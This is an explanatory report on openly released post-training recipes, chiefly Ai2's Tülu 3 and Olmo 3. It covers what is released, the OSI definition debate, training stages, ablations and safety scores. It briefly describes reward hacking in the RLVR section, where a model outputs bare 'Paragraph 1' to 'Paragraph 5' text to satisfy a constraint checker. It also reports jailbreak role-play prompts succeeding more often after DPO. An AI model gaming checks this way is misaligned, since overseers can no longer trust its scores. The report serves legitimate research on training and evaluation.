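# Open post-training recipes for language models: what is released, and what the openness gives safety research

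## What is post-training, and when is a recipe for it open?

Post-training is the part of a language model's training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. It follows pretraining, in which a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text. Post-training includes everything the developer does afterwards to shape how the model answers, reasons and refuses requests. A recipe is the data, code, settings and order of stages that another team would need to repeat a training run. Most developers keep their post-training recipes private, whether or not they publish the finished weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A few publish both. Whether this helps safety research depends first on exactly what a developer has published, and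 people call many different kinds of release "open".

### What post-training changes

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence: "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida in that year and a senator from Arizona, much as a web page listing office-holders might. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, post-trained that base model to make Tülu 3 405B, which treats the fragment as a question and answers it.

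In an odder example from University of Washington lecture slides, a base model given the prompt "Q: What is 2+2? A:" writes "Four. But when you differentiate it, it becomes 0." It then starts a new heading, in Chinese, about how fast one would have to travel to catch up with light. After post-training, the reply is only "2 + 2 equals 4."

In both examples the base model already produced the right fact. Post-training made the model respond to the person who wrote the prompt and stop when the response is complete. The difference is smaller in recent models. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* notes that base models have become more flexible because developers now use better data mixtures and add a "midtraining" stage before post-training.

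The recipes in this report mainly use three methods. The simplest is supervised finetuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a good answer, and trains the model to reproduce the answer. People can write these answers, but often another model, called a teacher model, does. According to its *Tülu 3* announcement, Ai2 used responses from GPT-4o in the SFT datasets it synthesised itself, and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code.

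SFT trains the model to imitate good answers, while preference tuning trains it on comparisons between better and worse ones. The data for preference tuning consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

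The third method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers, and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or testing whether the text obeys a stated constraint. The model gets a reward only when its answer passes the check. This works for mathematics, code and precise instructions, but it is little use for judging whether a refusal was tactful, because no program can confirm that.

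The order of the methods matters because a method can improve one skill while worsening another. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for its 405B model after each stage, showing changes that could not be seen from the final model alone. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat responses to a reference model's, the score rose from 30.4 after SFT to 49.8 after DPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DPO lowered the score slightly, from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

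### Degrees of release

At the closed end, a developer offers only an interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. The procedure may include pre-processing, post-processing and more than one language model. An outsider can send prompts and count the refusals, but cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter placed in front of it, and cannot confirm that next month's answers will come from the same system.

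An open-weight model removes those two obstacles. By the same paper's definition, the developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's full probability distribution over outputs for any input. An outsider can keep a fixed copy, run it without filters, examine its internal activations and finetune it. But an outsider still can't see where the model's behaviour came from, because the weights don't list the examples that produced them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can reproduce the model from scratch without the training code and data. The draft *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* acknowledges that missing training data may limit even the ability to study and modify the weights, and proposes "open weight" as the accurate name for such releases.

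Many developers also publish a technical report, from which a reader can learn the order of the stages, the algorithms and sometimes the rough amounts of data, and then attempt an imitation. Lambert and colleagues did this, and say that their recipe combines partial details of proprietary methods with published research. But a report is hard to check, because if the imitation falls short, an outsider can't tell whether the cause is the data, a setting, or a step that the report leaves out. Such releases rank low on the three-class scale of the Model Openness Framework, a grading scheme from the Linux Foundation. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a model whose developer published weights and training methods but no training data. The model received the framework's lowest rating, Class III, in January 2025.

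The next degree of openness is an open post-training recipe on a base model whose own data is secret. Tülu 3 is the standard example. Ai2 released its post-training data, code, evaluation tools and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each stage, but started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining text Meta has not released. An outsider can read every post-training example, remove some, train again and compare the results, which lesser degrees of release don't permit. But if a behaviour has no visible source in the post-training data, it may come from the base model, and outsiders can't search the pretraining data to check. Nor can they rule out that a suspiciously good benchmark score comes from benchmark questions in the pretraining data, even if they find none in the post-training data.

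Teacher models create a second gap. When GPT-4o writes the SFT answers, its tendencies pass to the new model through data that anyone can read, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how GPT-4o acquired them. Widder and colleagues, quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), state the general complaint harshly, calling many "open" models "effectively wrappers around closed models, inheriting undocumented data". They also complain that the developers don't provide their annotated RLHF data. The second complaint doesn't apply to Tülu 3, but the first still applies in part.

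A fully open model comes with weights, data and code for every stage, including pretraining. Examples are Ai2's Olmo models and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Of these, Olmo 3 includes a recipe for reasoning. In principle, an outsider can trace a fully open model's behaviour back through any stage to the text behind it, but this is hard in practice. Developers often pretrain on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to the lecture, and few outsiders have the resources to repeat that or even to search the data well. Training runs are also hard to replicate reliably, even for the people who first ran them.

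Lambert and colleagues call Tülu 3 "fully-open", a description that fits their post-training pipeline but not the model itself. Readers who miss this difference will expect too much from the model.

### The quarrel over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, maintains the settled definition of "open source" for software. On 28 October 2024 it published a counterpart for AI, under which people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, developers must provide the "preferred form to make modifications", which includes the complete source code used to train and run the system, and the weights under terms that OSI approves. People disagree about what developers should have to provide for data.

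The Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to describe their training data but not to release it. This "Data Information" must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must provide a complete description of all the training data, including its provenance, selection, labelling and filtering. They must also list all publicly available data and all data available from third parties, free or paid, and say where to get each.

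Some news accounts have blurred this point, though BigDATAwire (2024) reported it correctly. ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* said that developers must share and disclose training data, and an explainer in Down To Earth lists the training data as a key element of OSI's definition. OSI is partly to blame. Its answers to common questions (Open Source Initiative, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*) say of data that anyone may legally copy and reshare, "This must be shared," and count "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form, although the definition itself contains no such sentence.

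The difference may be small for web text, because others can use a list of sources to fetch most of it while the links still work, but it is large for post-training data. Developers typically make much of this data in-house, so it is neither publicly available nor sold by third parties. Read literally, the definition then requires only a thorough description, so a developer could keep every SFT example and preference pair private and still qualify if a skilled person could build something equivalent from the description. The answers page would require the same developer to release whatever data the law allows.

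Critics who find the definition too weak start from the freedom to study. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a language model involves understanding its training data or procedures, so weights alone cannot meaningfully satisfy that freedom. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports another objection, that partly secret data harms reproducibility, transparency and security. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for hobbyists who run models on their own machines, found that one group of members takes "open source" to mean replicable, with code, datasets and weights all available.

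Some members of the same forum take the opposite view. They regard the weights as an asset, like the artwork in an open-source game, and note that the traditional definition never required assets to be rebuildable. For them, code that runs the model is enough. Companies that release weights but withhold data have an interest in that reading, and Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* predicted trouble with Meta in particular. Others object that OSI's definition is all-or-nothing. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, told ITPro that OSI had taken a flawed "one size fits all" approach and that a spectrum would be better. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open source artificial intelligence definition 1.0* (2025) likewise calls it a "take it or leave it" approach and compares it with the graded Model Openness Framework.

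OSI defends its position mostly on legal grounds. Hospitals cannot publish patient records. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid republishing it, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. OSI argues that requiring the release of all training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that training data is not source code, because people who adapt a finished model don't necessarily start from its original data. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht agrees that the law is an obstacle, but in his blog post *Public Intelligence* he calls for models with an "open corpus" and for rethinking copyright to make one possible.

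The legal defence for withholding data is strong for pretraining text and medical data but much weaker for post-training data. Ai2 built and released a post-training set from clearly licensed public datasets and its own synthetic examples, so the law evidently does not always prevent release. Competition is more likely the reason most post-training data stays private. *Beyond the Binary* counts competition among the legitimate reasons for withholding components, and asks in return that developers say precisely which components they are sharing.

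The label also groups models in a way that is poorly suited to post-training research. Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. (OSI stresses that these results are not certifications.) Tülu 3 was on neither list, but by the definition's wording it should fail, because "Open Source weights" must come with the data information and code behind them, and those are missing for its Llama base. The release that did most to open up post-training would therefore be grouped with models whose developers published no recipe. A list of the released components is more useful for research than the label.

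### The original case for open recipes

Lambert and colleagues write that the data and recipes for post-training matter most, yet are also "the portion with the least transparency". According to Ai2's announcement, open projects flourished on synthetic instruction data in early 2023 and gained more from DPO on small preference datasets later that year. Progress in truly open methods then "largely stalled" while companies moved on to several rounds of training and more elaborate mixtures. Ai2 argues that without the data, others cannot reproduce results or learn how a particular finetuning strategy affects a model.

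The paper's evidence for the second half of the claim is a count from one leaderboard on one day. On 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on ChatBotArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chat models by users' votes, had released its post-training data. The paper gives no matching count for pretraining data, so this does not show that post-training was *less* transparent than pretraining.

The paper's own results support the first half better, at least for behaviour. Lambert and colleagues tested three models built on Llama 3.1 405B, namely Meta's own Instruct version, Hermes 3 from the company Nous Research, and Tülu 3. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge, they score 88.0, 84.9 and 87.0. On the average of six safety tests, they score 86.8, 65.8 and 86.7. Across three post-training recipes on one base model, scores therefore vary by about 3 points for knowledge and 21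 for safety behaviour. The comparison is limited because Ai2 ran it with its own test suite and the three developers did not all want the same behaviour from their models. The scores also don't show which part of a recipe produced the gap. To find out, a researcher needs the training data and the means to train again.

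## What does a complete post-training release contain?

Tülu 3 is a good worked example because Ai2 published nearly everything it used after pretraining and tested every stage with the same evaluation suite. Ai2 released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B) in November 2024 and added a 405B version on 30 January 2025. Newer recipes have since overtaken its scores, and Lambert and colleagues noted at the time that reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 were changing how developers train models.

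### The files and their uses

| Released item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR, at all three sizes | Find the stage at which a behaviour appeared or vanished, or restart training from there |
| SFT mix (prompts with answers) | Search for the examples behind a behaviour, remove them and train again |
| Preference mixes, one for each model size | See which responses the recipe favoured, or relabel the pairs |
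| RLVR prompts with checkable answers | Repeat the reinforcement learning, or look for ways to satisfy the checker without doing the task |
| Training code | Read the settings and implementation details that a report leaves out |
| Evaluation suite | Run the developer's own tests on any other model |
| Decontamination scripts | Check any dataset for overlap with the tests |
| Report, with negative results | Learn what the developers tried and dropped |

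These items are more useful when released together. With only the checkpoints, a researcher could show that DPO changed some behaviour but could not look for the preference pairs responsible.

Ai2 lists only one checkpoint per stage for each model, so anyone who wants to know when during DPO a behaviour changed has to rerun DPO and save intermediate checkpoints.

### From 23 million prompts to a training mix

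The recipe starts with a pool of 23,327,961 prompts, from which Ai2 chose 939,344 for SFT. Most of the prompts it left out came from OpenMathInstruct 2, a public collection of maths problems that makes up 94% of the pool. Ai2 took only 50,000 prompts from that collection, but kept about two-thirds of the rest of the pool.

Public datasets supply 57% of the chosen prompts, and the other 43% are synthetic prompts that Ai2 made. The public part includes 100,000 prompts from WildChat, which collects real people's conversations with chatbots, and 100,000 from Aya, a multilingual dataset. Ai2 accepted only datasets with clear licences and removed material that overlapped with its tests. Maths accounts for more than a third of the final mix and safety for about 12%. The safety prompts include plain harmful requests and adversarial ones that try to trick the model. They also include harmless requests,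 so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything that looks suspicious.

A language model asked for 100,000 maths problems tends to repeat a few patterns. To make its synthetic prompts more varied, Ai2 used about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, or personas, from a public collection called Persona Hub. It paired a persona such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks" with a request such as "create a coding problem", and GPT-4o wrote a problem to match. This produced about 220,000 maths problems, 35,000 Python problems and 30,000 prompts with precise instructions.

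For the precise instructions, Ai2 wanted requests that a program can check, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". It took the 25 constraint types in IFEval, a public benchmark for following such instructions, wrote one or two examples of each by hand, and had GPT-4o produce more. The training data therefore covers the same constraint types as the test, but not the same questions. This choice affected the results on new constraint types.

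Each prompt also needs an answer. Ai2 generally kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the others. Ai2 discarded answers that mentioned particular models or their developers, presumably because a model trained on them might claim to come from OpenAI.

To decide how much of each kind of data to include, Lambert and colleagues trained specialist models on data for one skill each and treated each specialist's score as a rough upper limit for that skill. They then combined the datasets, trained a general model, and added or removed data wherever it lagged behind the specialists.

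### Supervised finetuning

During SFT, the model receives a prompt and the start of the answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss over the whole dataset.

Ai2 trained on the data twice, in batches of 128 examples, with a maximum length of 4,096 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70B model. The final 8B run took 6 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 processors (GPUs), and the 70B run took 50 hours on 64.

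Those settings would fit in any technical report, but they weren't enough to get good results. Ai2 noticed that models trained with its own code scored below models trained on other systems, and traced most of the gap to the way a widely used software library averaged the loss. Suppose a batch has one answer of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. Averaging over all 1,010 tokens counts each token equally. Averaging each answer separately and then averaging the two results makes a token in the short answer count a hundred times as much as a token in the long one. Both procedures could be described as "the average loss". Ai2 switched to summing the loss, which weights all tokens equally, and then had to find a new learning rate. A recipe published without code could easily have omitted how the loss was calculated.

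Ai2 repeated SFT on the 8B model with one kind of data removed each time, to find out what each kind contributes. In the results below, GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and the average covers all twelve scores in the suite.

| Training data | Average | Safety | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 93.1 | 31.5 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 74.7 | 32.6 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 |
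| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 95.2 | 31.8 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 93.9 | 30.1 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 | 93.5 | 23.5 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 |

Removing the safety data lowers the safety score by more than 18 points. None of the other eleven scores changes by as much as 2 points, and a few rise slightly. Lambert and colleagues describe the safety data as "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning a developer can add or remove it with little effect on other skills. If that holds generally, it is evidence against the common worry that safety training makes a model less capable. But the results come from one small model, after SFT only, and the tests mostly count refusals.

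The model trained without dedicated safety data still scored 74.7, almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 75.2. Some of its remaining caution may come from refusals in the teacher models' answers to ordinary prompts, and some from Llama's pretraining. The ablation experiment can't separate these sources. A researcher with the SFT mix could search the remaining answers for refusals, remove them, and train again.

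Small differences in such tables may be noise, because two runs of the same recipe don't give identical models. Ai2 repeated SFT with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Five 8B runs had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drops in the table's first column are larger than this noise. At 70B, three runs scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and Ai2 kept the best. Someone who repeats the 70B recipe exactly could therefore score more than 2 points lower by chance.

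The base model also affects benchmark scores. Ai2 applied its SFT mix to two base models and got 49.4 on MATH with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, against 31.5 with Llama 3.1 8B. The post-training data was the same, so the 18-point gap must come from the base models.

### Direct preference optimization

The next stage needs pairs of responses. For each prompt, Ai2 picked four models at random from a pool of 22 and had each write a response. For some prompts, Ai2 also included a response from Tülu's own SFT checkpoint, which researchers call on-policy data because it comes from the model in training. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower means. The final mixes have 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302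 for the 70B model.

Ai2 used a closed model, GPT-4o, as the judge because it was easier, cheaper and faster to use, but Llama 3.1 405B worked about as well. In a trial on 10,000 prompts, training on GPT-4o's ratings led to an average score of 57.3, and training on Llama's led to 57.2. An outsider who wants a preference dataset free of closed models could therefore replace GPT-4o as the judge with little apparent loss in performance.

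DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, let *r* be the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

*r*(*y*) = log [ π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference. A positive *r* means that training has made the response more probable. The loss for one pair, with chosen response *y_c* and rejected response *y_r*, is

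loss = −log σ( β × [ *r*(*y_c*) − *r*(*y_r*) ] )

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how much a given gap between the two ratios counts.

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has moved *r* to +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is about 0.55, down from log 2 (about 0.69) before training, when *r* was 0 for both responses. Further training will keep widening the gap between the two values of *r*.

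The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same gap and the same loss, although the chosen response would be *less* probable than at the start. DPO trains the model to rank responses, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the chosen response more often.

The standard formula is also sensitive to length because *r* is a sum over all the tokens in a response. A long response can reach +2 through tiny changes in each token's probability, while a short one needs large changes. Human and automated judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can learn to write longer answers instead of learning what made the preferred ones better. Length-normalized DPO divides each *r* by the number of tokens in its response. If the chosen response in the example has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the ratios become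 0.01 and −0.01 per token. Ai2's final runs used this version with β = 5, which gives a margin of 0.1 and a loss of about 0.64. A β of 5 is much larger than a β of 0.1, but it multiplies much smaller numbers.

Lambert and colleagues report that only the length-normalized version of DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint in early trials. The checkpoint averaged 55.7, plain DPO with β = 0.1 reached 55.2, and the best length-normalized run reached 57.3. But they list only one setting for plain DPO and six for the length-normalized version, whose scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, so the comparison is uneven. Ai2 says in its announcement that the algorithms gave roughly similar results once tuned. The settings seem to have mattered at least as much as the formula.

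Another reason to choose DPO was that it took less compute than the main alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model against a separate reward model. In a controlled comparison, PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. The final DPO runs took 10 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70B model.

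In the trials, adding distinct prompts helped, but adding more response pairs for the same prompts hardly did. With 64,000 prompts, 383,000 pairs worked about as well as 64,000 pairs. Persona-based preference pairs for maths and code did not improve performance on either, so Ai2 left them out.

Ai2 also tried two larger methods without success. In online DPO, the model writes two new responses during training, a reward model picks the better one, and the pair goes straight into a DPO update. Ai2 tried this on maths problems and saw little or no gain on GSM8K and a lower score on MATH. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each SFT prompt, a judge keeps the best, and the developer repeats the whole pipeline with the improved data. Developers of leading models increasingly use this method, but Ai2 found that the gains were too small to justify the computing required, and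 that publicly available models were often poor at picking the best answer. Ai2 didn't explore either method thoroughly, so these results suggest where the difficulties lie but don't show that the methods can't work. Publishing them is still useful, because closed developers normally keep their discarded experiments private, and other teams then spend money repeating them.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

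For the last stage Ai2 assembled 29,946 prompts. About half come from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the rest combine ordinary requests with checkable constraints of the types in IFEval. A program checks each response, and the reward rule is

*v*(*x*, *y*) = 10 if the response is correct, and 0 otherwise.

A response that doesn't end properly gets −10. Ai2 again used PPO, but this program supplied the reward instead of the reward model. A second network, the value model, predicts the reward. PPO raises the probability of responses that do better than predicted, lowers the probability of those that do worse, and limits the size of each step.

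If training only maximised *v*, the model could drift anywhere that earned points. The full objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise the average of *v*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference, here the DPO checkpoint. It is the average of the log-ratio *r* over the model's own responses. With β = 0.05, the value in the final 8B run, a response with a log-ratio of 20 would lose 1 point out of a possible 10.

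When Ai2 set β as low as 0.01, the model produced meaningless text that satisfied the constraint checker. Some of this happened even at β = 0.1. One prompt asked for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs with a divider between them, and the model replied only with "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to 5. Lambert and colleagues present this among their examples of outputs *without* overoptimization, which is a lenient classification. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, and with the prompts, checkers and code, an outsider can reproduce it and study when it begins.

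Ai2 also tried adding a reward model's scores to the program's reward, which made the results noisier. Starting RLVR from the SFT checkpoint produced bigger gains than starting from the DPO checkpoint, but a lower final score.

This stage improved the 8B model by 1.7 points on MATH, 3.3 on GSM8K and 1.3 on IFEval. The 70B model gained 0.7 on MATH and nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5. For the 405B model, Ai2 used only the MATH problems and stopped after 75 steps because it ran out of computing budget. The model's MATH score still rose by 7.4 points.

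Ai2 (2025) concluded that RLVR helps mathematics more at larger scale, and noted a similar finding in the report on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. There is some reason for caution, because DPO had lowered the 405B model's MATH score by 3.5 points. Nearly half of that model's gain from RLVR only made up for this loss. At 8B, DPO had already raised the MATH score by more than 10 points. The 405B model's RLVR training also used MATH alone, while the smaller models split theirs among three tasks. Scale may well help, but these three runs differ in too many ways to measure by how much.

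The final RLVR runs took 65 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8B model, 60 hours on 48 GPUs for the 70B, and 46 hours on 256 GPUs for the 405B. Across all three stages, the final runs total about 800 GPU-hours at 8B and 7,300 at 70B. These totals exclude the many trial runs and the cost of GPT-4o's answers and ratings. A university group could plausibly repeat the 8B recipe several times with changes, which matters more for research than repeating the 405B recipe once.

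### What the checkpoints show about safety

The 8B checkpoints show how safety changed from stage to stage.

| 8B model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
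| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |

(The SFT checkpoint averages 60.6 here and 60.1 in the ablation table because Lambert and colleagues give it different MMLU and BigBenchHard scores in the two places.)

The overall average rises at every stage while the safety average falls at every stage. Safety is one of twelve scores in the overall average, so its drop of almost 8 points is outweighed by gains in chat and maths. Someone who saw only the final model would also have no reason to suspect a drop, because its safety average of 85.5 is about 10 points higher than that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

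More than half of the model's total loss across the six tests comes from Do-Anything-Now, where its score falls by 26 points. This test wraps harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk the model out of its rules, often by giving it an unrestricted character to play. The score barely changes on WildGuardTest, where more than half of the prompts are plain requests without tricks. The XSTest score improves. That test includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording, so some of the drop in the safety average may be part of a healthier tendency to refuse less often overall. But better judgement about harmless questions doesn't explain why role-play tricks work more often.

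On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the 8B model refused every request for misinformation after SFT, 85% after DPO and 80% at the end. It refused over 95% of requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs throughout.

Researchers cannot identify the cause from the checkpoints, but they can form a hypothesis from the released data. GPT-4o rated responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. If it sometimes rated compliance with a harmful prompt above a refusal, DPO would have taught the model to comply. Anyone can test this by searching the preference pairs for harmful prompts, reversing the pairs in which the refusal was rated lower, and rerunning DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

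The 70B model shows the same pattern. Its safety average is 94.4 after SFT, 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 after RLVR, with a similar collapse on Do-Anything-Now. At 405B the average falls by only 1 point from SFT to the final model, and RLVR raises it slightly. DPO and RLVR therefore don't inevitably cause the loss.

Safety scores can also inflate a model's lead in a comparison. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) announced that the 405B model had surpassed DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese open-weight model. Its average is 4.8 points higher than DeepSeek V3's when safety is included, but only 1 point higher when it is not.

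### Tests the developers did not look at

Developers who consult the same benchmarks throughout a project will tune their choices to them, even if no test question enters the training data. To measure this, Ai2 divided its tests into a development set, which guided its decisions, and an unseen set, whose scores it didn't examine while developing the models. Each skill has a development test and a matching unseen test. The results for the 8B model, from SFT to the final checkpoint, are below.

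| Skill | Development test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU: 65.9 → 68.2 | GPQA: 31.9 → 35.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard: 67.9 → 66.0 | AGIEval: 56.2 → 59.3 |
| Maths | MATH: 31.5 → 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 → 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval: 86.2 → 83.9 | BigCodeBench: 11.5 → 7.4 |
| Instructions | IFEval: 72.8 → 82.4 | IFEval-OOD: 17.6 → 24.3 |

Averaged over the five pairs, scores rise by 3.9 points on the development tests and 2.5 on the unseen ones, so the stages after SFT taught the model something general. The unseen scores are lower, but this doesn't prove overfitting, since several of those tests are harder. A more informative check is whether a change that helps on one test also helps on its partner.

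Training a model to follow some types of precise instructions often doesn't help it follow new ones. Ai2 wrote IFEval-OOD with 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Its SFT data included synthetic persona prompts that covered IFEval's own 25 types of constraint. When Ai2 removed the persona data, the IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while the IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0. Gains from later training stages did carry over somewhat to the new constraints. Lambert and colleagues found large gaps between the two tests for every model they compared, including Meta's, and suspect that developers generally overfit to IFEval.

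Removing the maths data from SFT lowered scores on both MATH and DeepMind Mathematics by 8 or 9 points, so that data taught real skill. DPO raised the 70B model's MATH score from 53.7 to 62.3 but left its DeepMind Mathematics score flat. Lambert and colleagues attribute this at least partly to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the trained models also used it on DeepMind Mathematics where it wasn't appropriate, which interfered with both their reasoning and the program that extracts the answers.

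On coding, Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages still improve performance on BigCodeBench, the harder unseen test. The 70B model's score does rise, from 12.2 to 21.6, but the 8B model's score falls at each stage. The test has only 148 problems, and the 8B decline amounts to about six of them, so neither result is strong evidence about the effect of the later stages.

The split also changes how Tülu 3 compares with Meta's models. On the development suite, Tülu 3 beats Llama 3.1 Instruct by about 2 points at both 8B and 70B, and it stays ahead when safety is excluded. On the unseen suite, Llama leads by 36.4 to 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 to 47.2 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues say Tülu 3 "generalizes well", and it does beat Hermes 3 on average at both sizes, but its lead over Llama doesn't extend to the unseen suite. That comparison may favour Meta, because nobody outside the company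 knows whether it used those benchmarks while developing its models.

Lambert and colleagues state that they have no unseen evaluation for safety, so every safety score for Tülu 3 comes from tests whose results Ai2 saw while developing the models. Two of the six tests, WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest, come from the same projects as two of the safety training sets, and a classifier from one of those projects, WildGuard, determines which responses count as refusals. Since 19 points on IFEval failed to carry over to new constraints, a reader can't assume that a safety score of 93.1, or even 85.5, would carry over to new attacks. Ai2 released checkpoints from all three stages, so anyone can check by running them on a safety test that Ai2 never used.

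## How does an open recipe for a reasoning model work?

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a "thinking trace", before it answers. For a maths problem, the trace may include a first attempt, a correction and a check of the result. Tülu 3 has no such step. In November 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3, a family of 7B and 32B models including reasoning versions, and followed in December with an update, Olmo 3.1. Both are fully open, so outsiders can get the pretraining text, which they couldn't for Tülu 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building the models and calls the whole sequence the "model flow".

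Olmo 3 has the same main post-training stages as Tülu 3: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its SFT examples can be much longer, up to 32,768 tokens compared with 4,096 for Tülu 3. It also uses far more compute for reinforcement learning, which took roughly 140,000 GPU-hours for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B and about 2,900 for Tülu 3 70B, a model more than twice the size.

### The base model has already seen reasoning

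Ai2 built the 32B base model in three steps. It first pretrained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. It then did two parallel midtraining runs, each on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material, and merged the resulting weights. Finally, it trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

Ai2 deliberately put instruction data and thinking traces into midtraining, including traces from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. On Ai2's maths tests for base models, midtraining raised the 7B model's average from 23.5 to 59.8 and the 32B model's from 48.4 to 69.7, though the long-input stage then lowered the 32B average by about 8 points. Much of the skill associated with reasoning models was therefore present before post-training began, and a habit such as rechecking a sum may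 come from either midtraining or post-training. Outsiders can search Olmo 3's data from both phases.

### Think, Instruct and RL-Zero

Ai2 post-trained the base model in three ways. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model, goes through all three stages (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning). Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a thinking trace and can call tools such as web search. Olmo 3 RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

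Instruct starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and then goes through its own SFT. Ai2 found that this raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8 in a 7B trial, and the resulting model still gave short answers with no leftover thinking traces. Anyone who wants to trace a behaviour of Instruct to its source therefore has to search two SFT datasets, one of which was meant for Think.

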